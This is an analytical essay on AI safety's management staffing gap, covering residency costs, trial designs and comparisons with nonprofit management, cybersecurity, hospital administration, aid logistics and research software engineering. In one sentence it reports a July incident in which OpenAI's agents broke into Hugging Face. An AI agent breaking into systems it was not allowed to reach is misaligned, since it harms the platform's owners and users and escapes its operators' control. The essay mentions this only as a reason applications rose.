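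Kairos thinks a large fraction of the 80 entered the field mainly because of its programmes. It points out that it reaches people early, that many had contact with no other programme, and that it surveys participants before and after. These are sensible reasons, but a student who knew only Kairos might, without it, have found BlueDot a month later. The 80 also came from all of Kairos's programmes, where most participants want to do research, so the figure isn't a count of managers.

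### What each added hire costs

No published budget separates the Generator Residency's costs from those of Kairos and Constellation. Stipends alone would come to $450,000 for 25 residents over three months, or about $56,000 for each of the eight added hires in the illustration. Housing, travel, project budgets and staff would cost extra. If the full cost were $60,000 per resident, the total would be $1.5 million, or $187,500 per added hire. The cost per added hire would be $150,000 if there were ten and $750,000 if there were two.

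Coefficient Giving's grant to Kairos is $50 million over two years. To match $187,500 per added hire, Kairos would have to add about 267 people, more than three times the number it identified after its first two years. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of the grant will pay for an incubator and for projects that aren't meant to place anyone.

A donor should also compare a programme with spending the same money on higher salaries. If an added manager stays for three years, $187,500 per manager equals an extra $62,500 a year. A nonprofit offering a chief of staff that much more might attract somebody with 15 years' experience, while a residency would more likely produce somebody with one or two. The residency would look better if higher pay mainly moved managers from one AI safety organisation to another.

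### The case for intervening

Each employer in AI safety would benefit from a good supply of managers, but none would benefit enough to train managers for the whole field. Suppose the $1.5 million residency adds eight managers, each worth $300,000 more to an employer than she costs. The total benefit is $2.4 million, so the residency is worth running. But if 40 employers have an equal chance of hiring the eight, each can expect a benefit of only $60,000, so none would pay $1.5 million for the residency alone. If all 40 contributed $37,500 each, each could expect to gain, but any of them could refuse to contribute and still hire a graduate.

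A donor that supports much of the field avoids this problem because it cares about all 40 employers. The same reasoning applies to competency frameworks, which cost money to write and which anyone can copy.

Programmes could recover some of their costs by charging employers, as commercial recruiters do. In the example, a fee of $100,000 for each of the 15 people placed would cover the whole residency, and an employer that gained $300,000 should be willing to pay it. AI safety nonprofits get much of their money from the same donors, so the fee might only move a donor's money around. Even then, an employer's refusal to pay $100,000 to fill a supposedly critical post would suggest that it needed to fill the post less badly than it claimed.

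Another argument for intervening is that AI safety research got many of its current recruits through deliberate programmes, rather than by waiting for universities to train them. Kairos also says that efforts to recruit generalists have increased since it and Constellation drew attention to the shortage in April 2026, and cites the MATS track as one example. If their article caused some of this increase, a small amount of publicity moved a lot of resources, as the 2018 campaign in effective altruism may also have done.

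Kairos also now estimates that its best participants need about five to nine months of training to do useful work, down from one to three years. If that is right, residencies could help even people who expect dangerous AI soon. But the new estimate covers only the participants Kairos considers most promising, such as the top tenth in SPAR. Kairos attributes the change mainly to people feeling more urgency and moving faster, for example by dropping out of university, so the new estimate isn't evidence that they learn to manage faster.

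### The case against

Programmes so far have mostly trained junior people, although employers complain most about filling senior posts. Kairos and Constellation wrote that "ambitious, competent junior people" could develop the skills the field lacks. Some will, and a junior chief of staff can free much of a leader's time in the first month. But a resident who has run one project for ten weeks isn't ready to be chief operating officer of an organisation with 80 staff. She first needs a junior post under a supervisor, and the field has too few supervisors. More juniors could therefore add to the work of its few experienced managers for a year or two before reducing it.

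Programmes also employ the kind of staff the field is short of. Kairos grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 in September and wanted 18 by the end of the year. It was advertising ten posts, including heads of Generator, its incubator and its talent operations. Base salaries for the senior posts were $140,000 to $195,000, and up to $270,000 in the San Francisco area. If about 50 operations posts are open across the field at any time, ten more is a large addition. Anyone capable of running Generator could probably be chief of staff at another organisation.

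Running a training programme can be a good use of staff even if they would otherwise have filled management vacancies. If three such people run a residency that adds eight managers, the field has five more than it would have had, but if the residency adds only two, the field has one fewer. Programmes run by people from outside AI safety, or by staff who would otherwise be doing research, would take fewer people away from management jobs.

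A third objection is that programmes encourage more people to apply than the field can employ. Rodriguez said that "we need literally everybody who can help". SPAR's latest round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. About 300 people a year already train for non-research jobs, while the 80,000 Hours job board has carried about 200 operations adverts a year, many presumably for people with more experience. Some participants leave secure jobs to take part, and programme leaders have told some experienced candidates to consider other careers.

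Disappointment harms the applicants most, but it can also harm the field. 80,000 Hours says that capable people may be the easiest to put off because they have high standards and good alternatives. It thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but admits that those who never get involved are hard to survey. A programme can limit the damage by publishing how many of its past participants found paid work, counting those who stopped looking in the total.

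The rise in SPAR applications also gives optimists some support. Many applicants said recent events had made them take AI risk seriously, including the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The number of strong applications also rose, though more slowly than the total. Public attention was bringing people in without anyone having to recruit them individually, although they were applying to a donor-funded research programme.

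The most serious objection is that nobody knows which problem the programmes need to solve. If employers can't recognise good outsiders, training another 25 juniors won't help those outsiders get hired. It might even make it harder for them, because employers could start requiring a residency, and a manager with a family can't easily spend three months in Berkeley. If good managers turn down jobs because they would have no say in strategy, a matching service would only introduce them to more jobs they don't want.

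Finally, a programme can grow faster than its staff can learn what works. One reader of Kairos's announcement warned that the organisation was trying many new things at once and probably overestimated how easily it could tell whether each was working. The announcement had described the new projects as bets and said Kairos would change them if its assumptions failed.

### A needless programme or a needless wait

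A donor can make the mistake of paying for a programme when the staff shortage would have ended anyway, or of waiting for it to end when it won't. Which mistake is worse depends on how much a filled post is worth.

Suppose a donor can run the $1.5 million residency now or wait a year to find out whether the field needs it. If it is needed, running it now gives the field an extra year of work from eight managers, each worth $200,000 a year more than she costs, or $1.6 million in total. If it isn't, the $1.5 million is wasted. Let p be the chance that it is needed. The donor should run it now if:

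p × $1.6 million > (1 − p) × $1.5 million

This is true when p is above about 48%. If each manager is worth $400,000 a year more than she costs, the threshold falls to about 32%. Counting the residents' own time as a cost would raise the threshold.

Here p is the chance both that the gap would persist and that this programme would help close it. A donor might be 70% sure that the gap will persist but only 50% sure that junior training would help close it. Then p is 35%, and the donor should wait or choose a different programme. Doubting that the gap will correct itself is therefore a weaker reason to fund any one programme than it first appears.

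Short timelines make waiting more harmful but also leave too little time for slow programmes. Generator advertised for residents in April 2026 and aims to place most of the job-seekers by August 2027. Anyone who agrees with Rodriguez that 2027 may be decisive should prefer introductions for experienced managers, who could start work within months.

The calculation also leaves out what the donor learns from the programme. A small residency that fails can close after one summer and still leave useful records. A large organisation with permanent staff is harder to close, and the people who know most about its results need those results to look good to keep their jobs. Small programmes therefore make sense even for a donor with considerable doubts, as long as somebody records what happens to both participants and rejected applicants.

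### Small trials

A residency could measure its own effect by admitting its best applicants as usual, then allocating the last places at random among applicants it considered about equally good. A year later, it would compare the share of each group in the draw who had comparable jobs. If 60% of those admitted by the draw and 40% of those rejected by it had one, the residency would have raised the rate by 20 percentage points.

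A trial needs about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%. With 15 randomly assigned places per cohort, Generator would need six or seven cohorts to reach that number, though several programmes could reach it sooner by pooling their results. SPAR has enough applicants to run the trial in one round.

Another trial could help to identify the cause of the gap. High Impact Professionals or 80,000 Hours could randomly assign experienced managers who want to enter the field to three groups. The first would get a list of suitable posts and an explanation of what employers look for. The second would also get introductions to employers. The third would get all of this and a short paid project with an AI safety organisation. If all three groups found jobs at the same rate, the field would need little more than better information. A higher rate in the second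 group than in the first would suggest that employers had been overlooking people, and a further rise in the third would suggest that applicants had lacked experience or a way to show it.

To measure displacement, the trial's organisers would also need to ask each employer, before it made an offer, whom it would hire if its first choice said no. An employer that named somebody equally good would have filled the post anyway, whereas one that would have advertised again gained someone it couldn't otherwise find.

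Talent Commons could test more cheaply whether matching works by giving employers access to its database in stages, in random order. If it works, employers with early access should fill posts faster and hire more people from outside their own networks than those still waiting. If they only hired faster, the database would have saved time without helping them reach new people. If they filled posts by hiring one another's staff, the total number of vacancies would stay the same.

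## Predicted shortages in nonprofit management and cybersecurity

Nobody has run such trials in AI safety, but people announced shortages in two much larger fields long enough ago that we can check what happened. In 2006, a consultancy forecast that American nonprofits would need several hundred thousand new senior managers within ten years. In cybersecurity, a professional association published estimates of the global worker shortage for years but has since stopped.

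### The forecast of 640,000 managers

*The Nonprofit Sector's Leadership Deficit* (Tierney, 2006) forecast that American nonprofits would need about 640,000 new senior managers from 2007 to 2016, 2.4 times as many as they then employed. The forecast covered only organisations with revenues of at least $250,000 a year and left out hospitals and universities. Tierney wrote it for the Bridgespan Group, a nonprofit that advises other nonprofits and helps them recruit managers.

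His team first projected how many such organisations there would be, assuming that each size group would keep growing as it had from 1995 to 2004. They then looked up the senior managers at 100 randomly chosen nonprofits. The smallest organisations had 1.9 on average and the largest had 4. Finally, they estimated how many managers would leave:

new managers needed = posts added by growth + managers retiring + managers leaving for other work

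The 2.4 ratio implies that these nonprofits employed about 267,000 senior managers. The number of organisations was growing by almost 6% a year, and Tierney assumed that 14% to 16% of managers would retire or leave for other work in 2006, partly because many baby boomers were reaching retirement age. Together, growth and departures would create a need for new managers equal to about 21% of 267,000, or 56,000, which matches Tierney's figure for that year. For 2016 he expected a need for 78,000, with 35,000 filling posts created by growth and 43,000 replacing people who had left.

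The total depended heavily on these assumptions. Halving the growth and retirement rates reduced it to 330,000. Faster growth, twice as many retirements and larger management teams raised it to 1.25 million.

These figures don't show a shortage, because the model didn't estimate how many suitable people would want the jobs. A school district that replaces 10% of its teachers every year has to hire as many teachers over a decade as it employs today, and may never have trouble finding them.

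Tierney gave other reasons to expect a shortage. In Bridgespan's experience, a search for a senior nonprofit manager typically produced one to three qualified candidates, compared with four to six in business. Nonprofits filled only 30% to 40% of senior posts by promotion, while businesses filled 60% to 65%. Nonprofits also tended to hire friends, or friends of friends, much as AI safety organisations do now. He recommended better pay, more spending on management, and recruitment from business, government and the armed forces.

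Bridgespan published several responses with the forecast. In *What About the Market?*, Jan Masaoka, who ran a support organisation for nonprofits, compared the forecast with an earlier scare about a shortage of accountants. More young people and immigrants had entered accounting, older accountants had stayed longer, others had come back, and firms had reorganised their work. She expected nonprofits to find managers in similar ways. But the accounting profession had also paid for scholarships, student clubs and careers days, so the market had not adjusted entirely on its own.

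Johnson (2009), in *The nonprofit leadership deficit*, made this argument more fully. She confirmed that nonprofit leaders were getting older, but expected that higher pay, later retirement, better-trained young people and mergers would reduce the effect.

### Who filled the posts

Bridgespan checked its forecast nine years later in *The Nonprofit Leadership Development Deficit* (Kramer and Landles-Cobb, 2015). Kramer and Landles-Cobb surveyed 438 senior nonprofit executives, interviewed dozens of current and emerging leaders, and reviewed 20 other studies. They concluded that demand for managers had grown about as much as predicted, but that supply had grown with it and organisations had largely filled the posts.

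The survey figures suggest that Tierney's model was reasonably accurate about the number of openings. Respondents had filled 43% of senior posts in the previous two years, or about 21% a year. Around 6% of leaders a year had left for another organisation. Tierney's count excluded moves between nonprofits, so subtracting these departures leaves roughly 15% a year, close to what his assumptions imply for that period.

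Tierney was right about the openings, and Masaoka and Johnson were right that people would fill them. But Tierney didn't expect hundreds of thousands of posts to stay empty. He thought that if good candidates didn't come forward, boards would either persuade themselves that a weak candidate was good enough or cut the job. A survey showing that organisations filled their posts therefore can't refute him.

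Kramer and Landles-Cobb make a similar point in a footnote. They say many people wrongly took the forecast to mean a shortage, when Bridgespan's concern was the quality of leaders. But they also write that the fear of finding too few high-quality leaders "went unrealized", and they give no measure of quality.

Bridgespan's *Finding Leaders for America's Nonprofits* (2009) gives the best breakdown of where new managers came from. It surveyed 433 executive directors at organisations with revenues of at least $1 million. Between June 2007 and December 2008, these organisations filled 25% of senior vacancies by promotion, 41% from other nonprofits and 21% from business.

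Moves between nonprofits don't change the number of managers in the sector, so counting every opening can make a shortage look worse than it is. NonProfit PRO's *Nonprofits Seek to Fill 24,000 Leadership Roles in Downturn* reported Bridgespan's estimate of 77,000 senior openings in 2008, 43% more than Bridgespan had forecast. If 41% of those went to people who already held senior posts at other nonprofits, the sector needed about 45,000 new senior managers, fewer than the forecast. The true number is probably higher, since some of that 41% would have been moving up from junior posts.

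By 2015, Bridgespan was more worried about turnover than recruitment. A quarter of senior leaders had left their jobs within two years. About half of those had gone to another organisation, and more had been asked to leave than had retired. Only 6% of all leaders had retired in those two years, although executive directors in 2009 had expected retirement to become the main cause of vacancies. Replacements most often came from other nonprofits, so filling a vacancy at one often created a vacancy at another.

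### What pay, hiring and programmes did

Ordinary hiring almost certainly filled most of these posts. Training programmes included a week-long academy for promising managers, which American Express paid for, and an 18-month fellowship from the Annie E. Casey Foundation. But a programme that trained a thousand managers a year would have supplied fewer than 2% of the people Tierney thought nonprofits would need. Only 1% of foundations' grant money went to developing leaders, and 58% of the executives surveyed in 2015 had received no money earmarked for this in the previous two years.

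Universities were already responding to demand before the forecast. The United States had 17 graduate programmes in nonprofit management in 1990 and more than 90 by 2006. Students who paid for those degrees were funding their own training, as Becker's theory would predict, though donors may have helped some universities set up the programmes.

The recession of 2008 and 2009 probably helped too, by putting experienced business managers out of work just as nonprofits were looking for them. Even so, 60% of executive directors in the 2009 survey expected to find few qualified candidates. Three-quarters also said that fit with the organisation's culture was very important, which a manager from business would find harder to prove than ability to do the job.

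Serving on a board let two people in Bridgespan's examples learn about nonprofits, and show an interest in them, without giving up a salary. Keith Weaver, who had spent 30 years in insurance, joined the board of MicroEnsure, a nonprofit that provides insurance to poor families. He helped plan its growth and became its chief financial officer later the same year. Yvonne Petrasovits moved from an investment firm to run a literacy charity after more than ten years on another nonprofit's board. Bridgespan chose these examples because they had worked, so they don't show how often board service leads to a nonprofit job.

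The effect of pay is less clear. Tierney thought advertising a chief operating officer's job at $100,000 instead of $70,000 would attract people who had run more complicated organisations. But more than half of the executives surveyed in 2015 still blamed low pay for some of their trouble keeping staff. Half blamed a lack of opportunities to develop, which employers can fix more cheaply.

DonorsChoose.org, which raises money for classroom projects, grew from 25 employees to 75 in eight years without losing any of its seven executives. Its chief executive gave them larger jobs as it grew, and his vice-president for operations became chief operating officer after two years. The organization grew by only about 15% a year, which gave people time to learn. An AI safety nonprofit that doubles in one year would have to give its managers larger jobs much sooner.

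Some of the difficulty may come from the jobs themselves. A survey of 877 nonprofit leaders in New England, described in Nonprofit Quarterly, suggested that there were enough capable successors but that the job of executive director put them off. In *Fewer People Want to Lead Nonprofits. What's the Answer?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2024), a commentator still described falling interest in these jobs. The experienced managers who turned down senior operations jobs in effective altruism had a similar complaint. Higher pay or a training course would do little to persuade someone to take a job if she expects the board to overrule her every week.

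### Whether donors keep management thin

Another explanation is that nonprofits lack managers because donors won't pay for them. Overheads are costs that an organisation can't assign to a particular programme, such as accounting, computers and most of a chief operating officer's salary. Gregory and Howard argued in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (2009) that donors expect unrealistically low overheads, so nonprofits spend too little on them and report even less. Donors see the low reported figures, conclude that good charities can manage on very little, and expect even lower overheads next time.

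Gregory and Howard studied four organisations that served young people. The four reported overheads of 13% to 22% of their spending, but the real figures were 17% to 35%. None of their government contracts allowed more than 15% for overheads. Another nonprofit found that administering one government grant cost 31% of the grant, although the government had allowed 13%.

One of the four chief executives had long known that the organisation needed a chief operating officer but couldn't pay for one. When the board created the post, other staff objected because they had got used to doing without. By then, the employer might not have described the lack of a manager as a vacancy.

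A charity can't easily escape this alone, because it will look wasteful if it reports its true overheads while others keep understating theirs. Gregory and Howard therefore wanted donors to act first by asking what good results would cost and then paying for them.

In *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, Lecy and Searing (2014) tested whether overheads had fallen. They used tax returns from American nonprofits for 1985 to 2007 and allowed for differences in size and type of work. Reported overheads fell from 20.9% of spending to 18.3%. Administrative costs fell further, from 19.1% to 15.3%, while fundraising costs rose from 1.8% to 3%.

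For a nonprofit that spends $1 million a year, a fall of 2.6 percentage points amounts to $26,000, much less than a chief operating officer costs. For a nonprofit that spends $10 million, it amounts to $260,000, which could easily pay for a chief operating officer. The lost spending would therefore matter most to organisations already large enough to need senior managers.

The results support only part of the argument. Tax returns don't show whether nonprofits cut their overheads or just reported them differently, and Lecy and Searing suspected both. Despite pressure on overheads, nonprofits also spent a growing share of their money on executives and a shrinking share on other staff. They may have been paying more to attract good managers, or giving more people senior titles.

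The year-by-year estimates don't fit a self-perpetuating cycle perfectly either. Such a cycle should have kept pushing overheads down, but reported overheads were lowest in 2003 and had risen slightly by 2007.

Spending more on administration doesn't always help. Altamimi and Liu (2022), in a paper also called *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, studied American arts organisations from 2008 to 2018. The organisations' programmes did better as overheads rose, up to a point, and then did worse. Donors could therefore be making a mistake if they refuse to fund administrative staff, or if they fund more of them without asking whether they are needed.

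Donors have been slow to change. Bridgespan's *Pay-What-It-Takes Philanthropy* (2016) found that many grantmakers still paid the same low rate for overheads whatever a charity's actual costs. An experiment in *Breaking the nonprofit starvation cycle?* confirmed that high overheads put donors off, but also found that charities with high overheads could raise considerably more with a better approach.

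### The cybersecurity workforce gap

ISC2, a membership organisation that trains and certifies cybersecurity professionals, benefits when people believe the world needs more of them. Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* reports ISC2's 2024 figures, according to which the world had 5.5 million cybersecurity workers and needed another 4.8 million. ITPro's *Global cyber security skills gap widens to three million* describes an earlier ISC2 study that surveyed almost 1,500 people and put the gap at almost three million.

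ISC2 (2024) explained in a presentation that its gap of 4.8 million was the number of extra people needed to secure organisations adequately, not an estimate of open jobs. If all 4.8 million were vacancies, nearly half of the posts in the profession would have been empty.

Suppose a company has six security staff and a budget for seven, but its head of security believes it needs ten. By ISC2's definition the talent gap is four people, although the company has only one vacancy. When the company fills that vacancy, it stops recruiting. The gap is still three by ISC2's definition, but it would be zero if it included only posts that employers can fund but can't fill.

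A gap of this kind can persist even while many people join the profession. The European Union's cybersecurity workforce grew from about 1.2 million in 2022 to 1.4 million in 2024, but ISC2's estimate of how many people the EU needed grew just as fast, and the gap rose to 424,000.

The gap can also grow while employers cut jobs. ISC2 (2025) reported that layoffs, budget cuts and hiring freezes had increased the previous year, the same year ISC2 estimated the gap at 4.8 million.

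In December 2025 ISC2 published a survey of 16,029 cybersecurity professionals and, for the first time, did not estimate the global staffing gap. ISC2 said this was because respondents now considered a lack of skills a bigger problem than a lack of staff, MeriTalk reported. In the survey, 59% said their teams had critical or significant skills shortages.

Dropping the estimate doesn't mean the gap had closed. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cybersecurity Skills Gaps Now Outpace Headcount Shortages, ISC2 Workforce Study Finds*, 33% of respondents said their organisations lacked the budget to staff security properly, and 29% said they couldn't afford people with the skills they needed. Those answers suggest that higher pay would fill at least some posts, but that employers can't or won't offer it. More training might eventually make skilled people cheaper to hire, but it wouldn't give employers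 the budget to hire them.

A shortage of skills can also exist alongside a surplus of beginners, as it may in AI safety. If every employer asks for three years' experience, even for junior posts, new graduates can't get the experience that would qualify them.

A scholarship that requires graduates to work for a particular employer addresses part of this problem. The US government's CyberCorps programme, for example, pays for students' cybersecurity training in return for a period of government work. Graduates gain experience, and agencies can employ them for a while before better-paying employers recruit them. If most graduates leave for private companies when their obligation ends, the programme may still ease the wider shortage, but the agencies will need a new group of graduates every few years.

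### How far the comparisons apply to AI safety

The table shows how different the three fields are.

| | US nonprofit management | Cybersecurity | AI safety operations and management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 267,000 senior managers in 2006 | 5.5 million workers in 2024 | A few hundred people outside research |
| Published estimate | Managers needed for growth and replacement | Extra people needed for adequate security | None |
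| Growth | Almost 6% a year in organisations | Stalled worldwide in 2024 | About 50% a year across the whole field |
| Who pays | Many donors, governments and customers | Companies and governments | A few large donors, AI companies and governments |
| Formal training | Over 90 graduate programmes by 2006 | Degrees and professional certificates | Short courses and new residencies |

AI safety's gap should be easier to fill because the field is small. If one in a thousand senior managers at American nonprofits in 2006 had changed fields, 267 people would have moved, which is close to the few hundred who now do non-research work in AI safety. Many of those managers already knew how to deal with grants, boards and charity law. The world therefore has enough people with general management skills, and the difficulty must lie in attracting them, recognising them or teaching them about AI.

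AI safety's growth makes the gap much harder to fill. Nonprofits mostly found their managers while the number of organisations grew by about 6% a year. On Tierney's assumptions for 2006, they had to find new people for about 21% of senior posts each year, mostly as replacements. A field that grows by 50% a year and loses 10% of its managers has to find new people for 60%. In the earlier model of pay and vacancies, with slow adjustment, 6% growth leaves about 10% of posts unfilled, compared with 45% at 50% growth. The nonprofits' success is therefore good evidence that ordinary hiring can keep up with moderate growth, but it doesn't show whether hiring can keep up with growth as fast as AI safety's.

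Many cybersecurity employers can raise salaries without asking a donor, and a bank that suffers a breach loses its own money, so it has a direct reason to pay for the people it needs. But a third of cybersecurity professionals say their employers lack the budget for enough staff, so an employer that can afford more staff won't necessarily hire them.

Cybersecurity has recognised certificates, but most teams still report serious skills shortages. A certificate in AI safety management might help a hospital manager get past the first round of an application, but an employer couldn't tell from it whether she could run an organisation that was about to double in size.

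The overheads argument applies less well to AI safety than to other charities. A donor choosing among thousands of charities may compare them by their overheads because it has little other information. Coefficient Giving, AI safety's largest donor, can ask the organisations it supports why each of them needs a chief operating officer. It could also change how management is funded across much of the field by changing its own policy, whereas Gregory and Howard's solution needed thousands of donors to change together. But if it decided management was a luxury, many organisations would have no other funder to turn to.

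This advantage could weaken as employees of AI companies start to give away their money. Some of them will be new to philanthropy and may judge a nonprofit by how much it spends on research. Suppose an organisation with a budget of $2 million has to keep its overheads to 15%, as the government contracts in Gregory and Howard's study required. It would have $300,000 for administration. A chief operating officer who cost $200,000 would leave $100,000 for accounting, legal advice, computers and rent, so the organisation might well do without one.

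## How hospitals, humanitarian aid and research computing built support professions

American nonprofits and cybersecurity employers were recruiting for jobs that already had degrees, certificates or a known career path. AI safety management has very few of these, so it is more like support jobs that once lacked them too, such as hospital administration in the United States, logistics at aid agencies, and writing software for university researchers.

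### Two theories of how a profession forms

Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone*, studied the history of eighteen occupations and found that the established professions had developed in much the same order. People began doing the work full time, then a training school opened, and then practitioners formed an association. They next persuaded the state to license them, which kept other people out, and finally adopted a code of ethics.

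Wilensky didn't believe that every occupation follows this order as it grows. He expected very few to gain the authority of doctors or lawyers, and he explained the different paths of newer occupations by struggles over power and status. AI safety managers would be at the first stage, but the others may not follow.

He also thought that an occupation's chances depended on what its members know. Looking back at his article in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) called this his most original idea. Laymen think they already have the knowledge if it is too general, and somebody can reduce it to a set of instructions if it is too narrow. The strongest professions have knowledge between these extremes, and people learn part of it only by watching and practising under supervision.

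AI safety operations includes all three kinds. Most people think they can run a meeting, and anyone can follow instructions for filing an expense claim. Choosing thirty fellows from two thousand applicants is closer to Wilensky's ideal, but learning to do it requires an experienced supervisor, and the field has few.

In *The System of Professions* (1988), Abbott argued that studying one profession at a time was a mistake, because occupations compete for control of tasks. He called this control jurisdiction. Accountants and lawyers, for example, may both claim the right to give tax advice, and either group can expand its share of that work only by taking it from the other.

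On Abbott's account, who does the work now matters more than the number of vacancies. As AI safety's founders and researchers get busier, they can hand over the dull tasks and keep control of strategy. Some experienced managers turned down senior jobs in effective altruism because of this arrangement.

Both theories allow an occupation to professionalise without outside help, since practitioners can set up their own schools and associations. But Wilensky's theory predicts that an occupation will stall if its knowledge is the wrong kind, and Abbott's predicts that it will stall if a stronger group wants the same tasks. Neither theory covers how much difference a donor could make.

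### Hospital administrators

*Professionalizing and masculinizing a female occupation* (Arndt and Bigelow, 2005) describes how women dominated hospital administration in the United States in the early 1900s. Hospitals had almost nobody trained for the job to choose from, so they usually chose a nurse who had managed other nurses, or a doctor with some talent for administration.

Hospital managers formed an association about 35 years before they had a degree programme, whereas Wilensky's order puts the training school first. Eight superintendents met in Cleveland and founded the association in 1898–1899, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA 125th Anniversary, 1898-2023*. A professional college followed in 1933, with 102 founding fellows, and the first degree programme opened a year later.

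Michael Davis, who directed medical services at the Julius Rosenwald Fund, a foundation, led the creation of that programme at the University of Chicago. He thought hospital leaders were too absorbed in daily operations and knew too little about finance, strategy and managing people. According to Chicago Booth's *History of the Graduate Program in Hospital Administration*, students spent a year taking courses and then a year working in a hospital. The programme admitted only 19 people between 1934 and 1937.

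Fifteen other universities had copied the model within 30 years. By 1964, hospital administration programmes were producing about 300 graduates a year.

The Kellogg Foundation paid for much of this expansion. In an oral history from the University of Minnesota (2012), a graduate of the university's programme recalled that Kellogg had spent a fair amount of money on starting master's degrees in hospital administration. When the new programmes turned out to need teachers, he said, Kellogg began funding doctorates too and offered him four years of funding to become a teacher. AI safety's new residencies may also need a second round of funding to train teachers, because they too depend on experienced people to teach the first students.

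Demand was growing at the same time. In 1946 the Hill-Burton Act provided federal money for building hospitals, and in the 1960s the government began paying for the care of older and poorer patients through Medicare and Medicaid. According to Becker Medical Library's *Health Professions*, a history of women in medicine and related work, the two insurance programmes helped lead hospitals to appoint fewer doctors and nurses as administrators and more people with degrees in administration. Abbott describes this kind of transfer, in which one occupation takes over a task from another.

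Kellogg's contribution is hard to separate from the government's. Larger and richer hospitals might have persuaded universities to open programmes without the foundation, perhaps ten years later. If the government hadn't provided money, Kellogg might have trained administrators for hospitals that couldn't afford them.

The evidence that trained administrators ran hospitals better is weak. Chicago Booth reports that about a third of the programme's more than 550 alumni became chief executives or other senior executives, and that another third held senior posts such as vice-president. Hospitals clearly wanted these people, but the programme chose its students carefully, so many might have risen just as far without it. Their job titles also don't show whether patients did better or costs fell. A fair test would compare, over time, hospitals that appointed their first trained administrator with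 similar hospitals that kept a doctor or nurse in charge.

### Humanitarian logisticians

A logistician at an aid agency gets food, medicine and tents to the people who need them. The work includes buying supplies, clearing customs, storing goods and hiring lorries. In October 2004 the World Food Programme added a second aircraft to its service in eastern Chad, where a flight of under two hours could save aid workers a 950-kilometre drive that took up to two days.

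*Logistics training: necessity or luxury?*, by Thomas and Mizushima of the Fritz Institute, a nonprofit, explains why humanitarian logistics had not become a profession. Agencies rarely included logisticians when they planned a response, so other staff often didn't know what their plans would cost to deliver. Donors mostly paid for direct relief and left little for training between emergencies. Agencies also hired logisticians on short contracts, and many soon left, taking what they had learned with them.

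The effort to fix this began before the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, although people often date it to the tsunami. At a conference earlier that year, logisticians from several agencies decided to look into shared training and a certificate. The Fritz Institute set up a committee with members from the World Food Programme, UNICEF, Oxfam and others. The committee first had to write a definition of logistics, because the agencies didn't share one.

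The institute and its partners then sent a survey to about 300 logisticians, and 92 replied. Over 90% thought training directly affected performance and that standard training would be useful, but 27% had no access to logistics training. Most of the others learned from colleagues or in-house trainers, so what they learned depended on who taught them. The survey may overstate support for training, because people who care about it were probably more likely to reply and the institute went on to offer a certificate itself.

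After the tsunami, the Fritz Institute surveyed about 100 logistics officials at 18 of the largest agencies that responded. The institute concluded that too few experts, poor tracking of supplies and inadequate planning had hampered the relief effort, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Logistical Problems Marred Tsunami Relief Efforts* (2005). DC Velocity's *For faster relief* reports that 88% of the organisations that answered had moved their most experienced logisticians from other assignments.

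Moving experts can be right in an emergency, because a week's delay after a tsunami can lead to more deaths than a week's delay elsewhere. But it doesn't increase the number of experts, just as AI safety nonprofits don't create more chiefs of staff by hiring each other's. It also works less well when several emergencies happen at once.

Within a few years, the Fritz Institute launched its Certification in Humanitarian Logistics with a training company and Britain's Chartered Institute of Logistics and Transport. Logistics Manager's *Qualification in humanitarian logistics* presented it as recognition that empathy and a social conscience weren't enough. DC Velocity's *A matter of life and death* reports that students complete it on a computer and study subjects such as procurement, warehousing, transport, and managing vehicle fleets.

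Practitioners from the Red Cross, Oxfam, the World Food Programme and other agencies later helped the institute write a shorter self-guided course, partly funded by the American government's aid agency, USAID. CILT(UK)'s *CILT Certification in Humanitarian Logistics* says the course is also for people in commercial or military logistics who want to move into aid work, so it gives outsiders a cheap way to learn how aid agencies differ from companies and armies. AI safety could offer experienced managers a similar course.

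However, a certificate can't fix most of the problems that Thomas and Mizushima listed. An agency can still hire a better-trained logistician for only six months and leave her out of the planning. Enrolment figures also wouldn't show whether certification made relief arrive faster. To find that out, agencies would have to compare delivery times, losses and costs in operations with and without certified staff, allowing for how difficult each emergency was.

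### Research software engineers

Scientists use software for tasks such as simulating the climate and analysing genomes. People in universities wrote this software for decades, but according to the Alan Turing Institute, they had no formal way to receive credit for it and little chance of promotion.

In March 2012 eight people at a workshop in Oxford decided that the first problem for people who develop research software was that their job had no name. They chose "research software engineer" because the job needs both skills. *A not-so-brief history of Research Software Engineers* (Hettrick, 2016) describes a later study of 10,000 academic job adverts, which found about 400 software development jobs under almost 200 different titles. Someone searching for this kind of work would have missed most of it, much as experienced managers now overlook suitable jobs in AI safety because they don't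 recognise the titles.

Later that year, Baxter, Chue Hong and colleagues (2012) wrote in *The Research Software Engineer* that hiring contract programmers from business had usually failed because the programmers didn't understand research or how universities differ from companies. People who understood both programming and research were scarce, and they often left because they couldn't be promoted without publishing papers. Baxter and colleagues thought a good research software engineer needed at least ten years of training, including a doctorate and often some time in a software company.

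The Software Sustainability Institute, which had organised the workshop, made the new occupation the subject of its first campaign in 2013. Fifty-six people came to a meeting that year and voted to form an association. The Society of Research Software Engineering, the association's successor, dates the founding to 2013 in its *History* and to 2014 in *A brief history of the RSE movement*. The association had 633 members by August 2016.

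Some people objected that universities had managed well enough without the role, or that a software developer was just a technician. Others thought the problem was too big because researchers, funders and dozens of personnel departments would all have to change.

University College London found a practical solution in 2012 by setting up a central team of engineers. Most research groups need an engineer only some of the time. If 20 groups each need one for a day a week, none can offer a full-time job, but together they can employ four people. A team can keep its engineers when a research project ends, and a large enough team has senior posts to promote them into. In AI safety, fiscal sponsors and operations agencies already do something similar for payroll, but it would be much harder for five chief executives to share a chief of staff.

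Public money helped these teams spread. In 2015 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, advertised three fellowships, each paying for a fellow and one other person for five years. It received 211 applications and funded seven. The response suggests that many people already wanted this career and that universities lacked funded posts at least as much as they lacked candidates.

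Teams also grew quickly at some American institutions. Princeton had one research software engineer in late 2016 and expected to have 28 in 2023, growth of roughly 70% a year. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois went from five to 32 in ten years, or about 20% a year, according to *Research Software Engineers* (2022).

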